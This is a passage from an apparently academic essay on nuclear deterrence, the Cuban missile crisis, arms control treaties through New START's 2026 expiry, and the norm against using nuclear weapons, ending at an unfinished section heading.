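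Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that leaders competed because their arsenals were never as secure as Jervis supposed, an explanation less favorable to his theory. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and now has about a 90% chance. Better sensors also make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

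If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, attacking an enemy's 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 now. Two per silo would now leave about two, but the chance of destroying all 200 would still be only about 13% (0.99^200). Even with three per silo, there is an 18% chance that at least one missile survives. This supports the optimists whom NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes, who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas also argued in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of America's own missile submarines.

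An arsenal can deter well in calm times and still be dangerous in a crisis, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, reports the worry that smaller nuclear states might "go early and go massively". Waltz ruled this out by requiring that a state be able to wait before using its deterrent force. If Lieber and Press are right that arsenals are becoming more vulnerable, fewer states will meet that requirement.

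### Cuba, October 1962

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike, but he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

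Waltz cites Kennedy and Khrushchev as his example of nuclear caution, and their main decisions in the crisis support him. Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that a strike would destroy 90% of the missiles in Cuba but would not promise 100%, and the missiles that might survive were a strong reason not to attack. Both leaders made concessions, and Jervis thinks the settlement looks more like a compromise and less like an American victory as scholars learn more about it.

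American intelligence put the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at roughly a quarter of the true figure of more than 40,000. It also failed to discover that these troops had short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion. McNamara learned the full extent of this only in 1992. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. When Kennedy heard about the second plane, he said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

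For Jervis, that remark shows deterrence at work, since Kennedy's fear of losing control made him more willing to settle. That is partly right, but such fear helps only with dangers that leaders know about or can guess at. It would not have helped if Kennedy had ordered an invasion without knowing about the nuclear weapons on the beaches. By 1986, according to the National Security Archive (2024), McNamara himself had come to challenge the whole idea of crisis management.

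### What happened on submarine B-59

The most frightening episode of 27 October took place at sea, without either leader's knowledge. Four Soviet submarines had set out for Cuba at the start of the month, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. By late October the temperature inside was around 50°C, sailors were fainting, and the crews got most of their news from American radio stations. American ships hunted the submarines for days and dropped small explosive charges to signal them to surface.

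Accounts conflict about what happened next on one of them, B-59. The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board and told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi for *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, the submarine was still under water when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then calmed down, consulted the boat's political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and brought the submarine to the surface.

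Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and was not aboard B-59, said the danger came after it had surfaced. In his account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, American aircraft dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired close to the boat. He took this for an attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News prefers the first version because two other officers on board also remembered Savitsky giving the order under water.

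Arkhipov did not claim to have saved the world, though many writers now credit him with it. His only known public account is a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, in which he attacked the newspaper story about the torpedo as a slander on the Soviet armed forces. He said that if the captain had dived at the first burst of fire, nobody below would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it, because "that is war." He did not mention his own part in the decision.

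It is also unclear whether Savitsky could have fired the torpedo alone. Peace News reports that he needed the agreement of two other officers, but Russia still keeps the main records of the operation secret. Firing one nuclear torpedo would not have made a world war certain, since Kennedy would still have had to choose a response. But even on this cautious account, an exhausted captain had a nuclear weapon while he was out of touch with Moscow and unsure whether war had started. The bargaining between Kennedy and Khrushchev offered no protection if he guessed wrong.

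### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter planes took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor. But Petrov did not command any missiles, and the officers above him might have waited for radar confirmation, so the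 popular claim that he alone prevented a war is probably exaggerated.

On 25 January 1995, after the Cold War had ended, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from Norway on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase opened. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how seriously Moscow took the alarm.

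In all three cases people caught the mistake in time. They did not have long, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than fifteen minutes.

### Sagan, Waltz and luck

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks Waltz was wrong to base his case for safety on states, because military organisations look after the weapons, and they have routines, rivalries and a habit of hiding their errors. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argues that "more may be better", while Sagan argues that more will be worse because new nuclear states lack adequate controls.

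Sagan had already shown in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the old nuclear states were not so reliable either. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan argues that safety measures can themselves cause accidents, because every extra alarm makes the system more complicated and adds new ways for it to fail.

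Waltz had expected small nuclear powers to do better than this, since a few bombs are easier to control than thousands and their owners have strong reasons to be careful. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is slightly unjust to Waltz, who accepted that somebody might use a nuclear weapon one day and argued that the world would survive if weak states did so. Sagan seems to have the better of the argument about accidents, because the incentive to be careful, though real, did not prevent the wiring fault in Wisconsin.

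In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Pelopidas goes further and argues that we should speak of luck whenever factors that nobody controlled prevented a nuclear explosion. In his view, scholars often admit there were close calls but then treat survival as proof that leaders managed them well, which makes everyone overconfident about the next crisis.

A sceptic can answer that a system with many safeguards will produce many small failures without ever coming near disaster. If five independent checks each fail one time in ten, single failures will be common, but all five will fail together only once in 100,000 times. This calculation assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. But a crisis makes people tired, frightened and ready to believe the worst, so several checks can fail at once, and the failures on 27 October 1962 did happen close together.

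### What eighty years of peace can prove

If the chance of nuclear war in any year is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 80 years this gives:

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 80 years | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.24% | 83% | 17% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1%, war would be more likely than not over 80 years, but there would still be a 45% chance of avoiding it, as has happened. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 80 years without nuclear war rule out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. They favour low risks over high ones, but weakly. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

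This calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If 1962 carried a one-in-three risk and each of the other 79 years only 0.1%, the total chance of war was still about 38%. The ceiling also depends on the starting date, rising from 3.7% to about 4.9% if we count only the sixty or so years since both superpowers acquired secure second-strike forces. The record is also biased towards looking safe, because nobody would be left to read it if a war had killed everyone. This bias is small if most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

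History offers little basis for estimating the risk of nuclear war, so researchers have asked people for their judgments. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 experts and 41 forecasters with unusually good records, who estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the median estimates for human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 were much lower, at about 0.5% among experts and less than 0.1% among forecasters. All these numbers are opinions, and the fivefold gap between the two groups in 2024 suggests that people know very little about the risk.

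### Who carries the risk

Considine argues that states in the nuclear age have come to base their survival on the threat of annihilation, using weapons that could also destroy the nations they are meant to preserve. She recalls that Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. She objects that no bottle would contain a nuclear war, because fallout, and perhaps a nuclear winter, would reach countries outside the conflict.

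Her objection is that deterrence theory considers only whether the risk of nuclear war is low enough for the state that runs it. Some of that risk comes from keeping weapons ready to fire, and Schelling's kind of bargaining needs the danger to be credible, so no government can remove all of it and still deter in the same way. Suppose Americans would make up one in ten of the dead in a nuclear war. An American government that counted only American lives would accept ten times as much risk, for the same benefit, as one that counted everybody's. A perfectly rational Soviet government would do much the same, and deterrence between the two could be stable for decades while the rest of the world carried a risk it had never agreed to.

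Considine's own conclusion is less useful. She thinks the debate between supporters of deterrence and of disarmament makes no progress because both sides take survival as their goal, and that scholars should question that goal. It is hard to see how a government could act on this advice. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* is more practical. It also denies that fear can keep the peace forever, and proposes replacing fear with the kind of trust that now exists between France and Britain. A constructivist would find this natural, but nobody has shown how Washington and Moscow could build such trust.

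Defenders of deterrence reasonably argue that giving up nuclear weapons would not bring the risk to zero. Great powers fought two world wars in the thirty-one years before Hiroshima, and disarmed rivals could race to rebuild their bombs in the next crisis, when the first to finish would be tempted to use them. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) went further and denied that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his expectation that a few well-chosen warheads would probably "bring rapid deescalation". This expectation places a lot of confidence in leaders who would be bargaining amid ruined cities, with damaged communications and no experience of anything similar.

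The comparison with conventional war is more persuasive, and it can be roughly quantified. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the world would suffer a war on the scale of 1939–45, with 70 million dead, on average once every fifty years. That is 1.4 million deaths a year. If deterrence prevents all such wars but a nuclear war would kill a billion people, deterrence saves lives on average as long as the yearly risk of nuclear war is below 0.14%. The experts' median estimate of 0.24% is above that threshold and the forecasters' 0.05% is below it, though both groups were estimating the chance of a catastrophe much smaller than a billion deaths. Deterrence may well have been good for humanity, but only if the risk of nuclear war is very low, which cannot be established from eighty years without one.

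## Nuclear treaties from 1968 to the end of New START

Governments have used treaties as well as deterrence to try to prevent nuclear war. From 1968 they negotiated limits on which countries could have nuclear weapons and on how many long-range missiles and bombers the superpowers could keep. The world's stock of warheads fell from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. Liberals count the treaties among their best evidence that rivals can cooperate under anarchy. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and the two governments have not replaced it.

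### How a regime makes cooperation pay

Keohane's argument in *After Hegemony*, now usually called liberal institutionalism, is about regimes, meaning the rules, procedures and organisations that states accept in one area of policy. An arms control regime has no police force, but it can change what self-interested governments choose to do, partly by giving them information. A government that cannot see its rival's missiles has to guess how many there are, and a cautious one will guess high and build more of its own. Both sides have to guess less if they declare their forces and admit inspectors.

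Regimes also make bargaining easier. Negotiators may need years to agree on what counts as a bomber or a launcher, but those drafting the next treaty can reuse their definitions. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took nine years to negotiate, while New START, which borrowed a good deal from it, took about one.

Finally, regimes lengthen what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called "the shadow of the future", the weight that players give to later rounds of a game. Regular meetings and data exchanges replace one large gamble on a rival's good faith with many small ones, and a state that cheats in one round loses the benefits of all the later ones.

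The prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly by two states with no fixed end, can show how much a government must value the future before it will keep its word. Game theorists usually write *T* (temptation) for the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates, *R* (reward) for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) for mutual defection and *S* (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating while the other defects. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is low if a government is impatient or thinks the game may soon end.

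Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − δ). A cheat gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government will keep the agreement if the next round matters to it at least half as much as this one.

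This assumes that the other side notices the cheating at once. If it takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheater collects *T* in all of them, and δ^*k* must be at least 0.5. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84. Inspections shorten the delay, so they help even if they cannot stop anybody from cheating.

### When one defection is enough

The formula also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that a single defection has a probability *w* of winning the whole contest, after which the winner enjoys *T* for ever and nobody can punish it. The condition becomes

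δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(1 − *w*)(*T* − *P*)]

With the same payoffs, a 20% chance of winning outright raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. At 50% the threshold is 1, so a government would have to value the distant future exactly as much as the present, and above 50% no amount of patience is enough.

A war could also end the game for everyone. Suppose a leader's δ is normally 0.9, but the leader sees only an even chance of getting through the present crisis without a war. The effective δ is then 0.45, and cheating becomes the better choice. The shadow of the future is therefore weakest in a crisis, when the two sides most need it. After a war that destroyed both sides, there would be no later round in which to punish anyone or learn from the mistake.

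Nuclear arms control mostly avoided this problem because of deterrence. By the late 1960s each superpower had a secure second-strike force, so hiding a few dozen missiles would not have let either win a war, and *w* was close to zero. This fits what Powell's argument implied about 1946, that control would become easier once each side could ruin the other.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the treaty allows them to keep theirs for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants.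 In return, these members get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarming (Arms Control Association, *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat*, 2026).

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

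It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty, because the governments least interested in a bomb were the most willing to promise not to build one, and many others already relied on an American or Soviet alliance. North Korea shows the difference between detecting a violation and punishing it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

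The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also lopsided. Inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them, but nobody checks the nuclear-armed members' promise to disarm, which has no deadline. In 2017, frustration with this led 122 states to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### From SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might dare to strike first. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries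 fitted missiles with several warheads each and their arsenals kept growing.

START, which the two governments signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to require deep cuts in long-range weapons. It also let each side inspect the other's bases.

| Treaty | In force | Main limits on each side | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I** | 1972–1977 | Missile launchers frozen at the number built or under construction | Satellites |
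| **SALT II** | Signed 1979, never ratified | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers | Satellites |
| **START** | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections |
| **New START** | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data, up to 18 inspections a year |

Under New START, an inspector could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and sent each other about 25,000 notices of changes to their forces. In March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, within the treaty's limits.

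The real number of weapons was higher, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,770 American warheads are deployed, including 300 at bomber bases and 100 short-range bombs in Europe that the treaty did not cover.

### How the system came apart

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it promised to stay within the numerical limits. The two sides therefore lost most of the information the treaty gave them about each other's nuclear forces three years before the limits expired.

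In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that it had omitted Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons. He also told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL). China's ambassador answered that his country would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does.

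The NPT is still in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review it, and failed to adopt an eight-page final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

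The 11th NPT review conference was the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the habit of letting one regional dispute dominate the meeting. The failure doesn't change any country's legal obligations. The attacks on Iran may do more harm than the lack of a final document, since governments that accept inspectors expect this to make them safer. Iran is an awkward example, though, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

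### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point statement. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable for the dialogue, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement would not force any country to comply.

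The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient". In January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had used the same sentence about nuclear war and also named a world without nuclear weapons as their final goal. The five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. These criticisms are fair, but China had rejected three-way talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019, so even a vague promise from Xi to take part in a dialogue is a small change.

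### Warheads in 2026

According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), about 9,745 of the world's warheads were in military stockpiles for possible use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. The total number of warheads, including retired ones, is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and they are doing this more slowly each year.

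| | Warheads in military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3,700 | 1,770 | 659 |
| **Russia** | 4,400 | 1,796 | 540 |
| **China** | 620 | up to 34 | 492 |
| **All nine nuclear states** | 9,745 | 4,012 | – |

These figures are mostly estimates. The Russian warhead figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), and the head of US Strategic Command puts the Russian stockpile slightly higher, at about 4,600. The last column comes from *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), which uses numbers from September 2022 for the United States and Russia because those are the last the two countries exchanged.

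China has the fastest-growing arsenal, though nobody outside China knows how large the government wants it to be. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China had been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2023 and had finished or nearly finished some 350 new missile silos. Kristensen and Korda's latest estimate of the arsenal rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025. Lewis expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. To reach even Lewis's figure, China would have to return to its earlier pace of nearly 100 a year.

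### A cap of 700 launchers

Lewis proposes that the promised dialogue begin with an easy step, in which each of the three presidents states that his country will keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two do the same. This was New START's limit, and all three countries are already below it. China would have about 642 even if it put a missile in every silo. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, so the pledge would need no inspectors. A limit on warheads would require inspections on a scale far beyond anything China has accepted.

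Lewis acknowledges the cap's weaknesses. Russian and American negotiators wrote the counting rules for their own forces, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to an empty Chinese silo or a bomber such as the H-6N. The cap would also repeat SALT's mistake of limiting launchers but not warheads. A country with 700 missiles could deploy 700 warheads, or 2,100 if it put three on each missile.

A three-way pledge is also harder to enforce than a two-way one. If China went above 700, the United States could punish it only by going above 700 too, which would release Russia from its promise even though Russia had kept it. But the pledge fits the repeated game quite well, because a rival would see a new missile field long before it was finished, and a few extra missiles would not win a war.

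Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, proposes almost the reverse, a new treaty between the United States and Russia that focuses on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits. This is closer to Keohane's view of what institutions are for. Satellites cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, so the treaty would also do more to prevent worst-case guesses about the number. But it would leave out China, and Russia has not admitted an inspector since 2020. Lewis's pledge seems the more achievable first step, mainly because it requires so little.

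### Did the treaties reduce the danger?

Many realists think arms control has little effect of its own. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), Mearsheimer argued that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power. The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), claiming that states can agree on arms control only when they are on good enough terms not to need it.

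The timing of the treaties supports the realist view. The superpowers agreed to SALT when their forces had become roughly equal. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving, and let New START lapse once China had become a third large nuclear power. DiNanno's reason for not wanting another two-country treaty is close to a textbook realist argument.

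However, the details of the treaties suggest that they did more than record what states would have done anyway. START made Moscow give up half of its 308 heaviest missiles, which carried ten warheads each. These missiles were especially dangerous in a crisis because an attacker who used two warheads on one silo might destroy ten, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first. A weakening Soviet Union might have retired some of them for lack of money, but its generals valued them highly. Governments also would not have haggled for years over counting rules, or let foreign officers look under the nose cones of their missiles, if the result made no difference to them.

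Russia says it is still observing New START's limits, although the treaty has expired. A liberal can take this as a sign that the arms control regime has survived without the treaty. A realist can reply that Russia is short of money and would rather avoid an arms race. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, thinks Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could. If she is right, Russia's restraint is somewhat better evidence for the liberals, but ten months is a short time and does not settle which reading is correct.

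Both sides also have trouble explaining why Moscow wanted the ABM Treaty. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told American officials that defending one's country was moral and attacking was not. Five years later his government agreed in the treaty to leave nearly all its cities without missile defences. The constructivist Emanuel Adler argues that American arms control experts had gradually taught Soviet officials to see such defences as destabilising. Soviet leaders may equally have feared losing an expensive race to build them, which is compatible with Adler's explanation.

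Liberals are probably right that the treaties lowered the risk of war, chiefly by replacing guesses with information and by removing some of the weapons that made striking first most advantageous. The fall from 70,000 warheads is weaker evidence for their view than it looks, because much of it came from the end of the Cold War and from cuts, especially in short-range weapons, that no treaty required. Realists better explain when the treaties began and ended.

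### What the treaties left in place

Even if both countries had obeyed New START perfectly and forever, each could have kept 1,550 deployed warheads and any number in storage. The ABM Treaty went further by protecting their ability to destroy each other, since its purpose was to keep each country vulnerable to the other's missiles.

Liberal institutionalists would call this outcome a success, because in their theory cooperation succeeds when it makes the participants better off than they would be without it. In the repeated game, this means getting *R* instead of *P*, and the theory has no test of whether *R* is good enough. But *R* may include a small chance of catastrophe in every round. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk of nuclear war from the experts' median estimate of 0.24% to 0.12%. The chance of at least one war over 80 years then falls from 17% to 9%. This is a large benefit,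 but the remaining risk is still terrible to accept permanently. As with deterrence, neither player's payoffs include the losses of people in other countries.

A liberal can fairly answer that no treaty on offer would have abolished the weapons, and that the negotiators of START and New START saw them as steps towards further cuts. The NPT also includes a promise to disarm. But under liberal theory, the nuclear powers have little reason to keep that promise once they are content to manage their rivalry, because other states have few ways to punish them for breaking it. The treaties also did little about how quickly the remaining weapons could be fired. In January 2026, while New START was still in force, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on missiles at high alert, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Nearly all of them were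 American or Russian.

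## The norm against using nuclear weapons

The treaties between the superpowers limited how many nuclear weapons each could have, but did not forbid their use. Yet no government has used one in war since 1945, even against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The United States settled for a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains these cases poorly. Constructivists explain them partly by a norm against using nuclear weapons, which some call a taboo.

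### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to accept a new standard. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found the Red Cross, which promoted the idea that armies should treat the wounded and their medics as neutrals. In the second stage, called a cascade, other governments follow because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

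The cascade begins at a tipping point, which rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, about a third of the total at the time. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Which states join also matters. About sixty governments supported a ban on landmines by May 1997. Britain and France, which both made landmines, began to support the ban in the middle of that year, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty in December.

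Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the justifications people give. For example, the US government explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, and it would have had no reason to do so if nobody thought landmines were wrong.

Constructivists distinguish two ways a norm can work. A regulative norm restrains states from doing something they would otherwise do, as a speed limit restrains drivers. A constitutive norm shapes a state's identity. A government that obeys a norm only to avoid the consequences of breaking it will break it when those consequences become less severe or nobody is looking. If its officials believe that a civilised country doesn't do such things, they may never consider breaking the norm.

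### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

There was no taboo against using nuclear weapons in 1945. Most American leaders saw the atomic bombings as a continuation of the firebombing of German and Japanese cities, and about 85% of the public approved. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how this changed. The day after Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the bombs under civilian control. Two years later a UN commission grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction".

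After Gromyko's plan failed, the Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on using nuclear weapons. In 1950 a communist-led petition for a ban collected 500 million signatures, and a worldwide protest movement grew during the decade.

This history is hard to reconcile with the view of some realists that norms serve the strong. The United States resisted the taboo for years because it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and the states without nuclear weapons had the most to gain from the taboo. The Soviet proposals, however, were ordinary power politics, since a ban would have taken away an American advantage. Tannenwald includes this kind of rivalry among the taboo's causes.

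### Korea, Vietnam and Iraq

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, tested the idea on American decisions in wars where the enemy had no nuclear weapons. She reasoned that if only material factors mattered, officials would discuss targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, some would also say that using the bomb was wrong, or complain that other people thought so.

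In 1950, during the Korean War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they had too few atomic bombs to use any in Asia, and saw few useful targets in Korea. A State Department official warned that the world regarded the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953 with a much larger stockpile, wanted to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons. That March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on them "would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that, for the time being, world opinion made it impossible to use the bomb.

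These complaints are the best evidence in the article, because Dulles was speaking in private and had no reason to invent a constraint he hated. But they do not show that the taboo prevented the use of nuclear weapons in Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the truce talks failed, and a few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald concedes that this outcome was partly luck, and argues that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision.

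By the 1960s some officials did not even want the use of nuclear weapons to be studied. In 1965 State Department planners opposed every design that Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described to them, including one in which the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States and only conventional effects would reach the battlefield. In 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington quickly closed it down for fear of a leak. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of this period, insisted in 1997 that using nuclear weapons had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and that world opinion had nothing to do with it.

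President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff planned a huge attack on North Vietnam, called Duck Hook, which might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests that October. The norm seems to have been constitutive for McNamara but only regulative for Nixon. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have held back if he could have used small nuclear weapons in secret.

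Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." Tannenwald noticed that the norm against nuclear weapons had the unwelcome side effect of reducing criticism of other ways of causing great destruction. American and allied aircraft wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and shortages.

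### Was the bomb simply no use?

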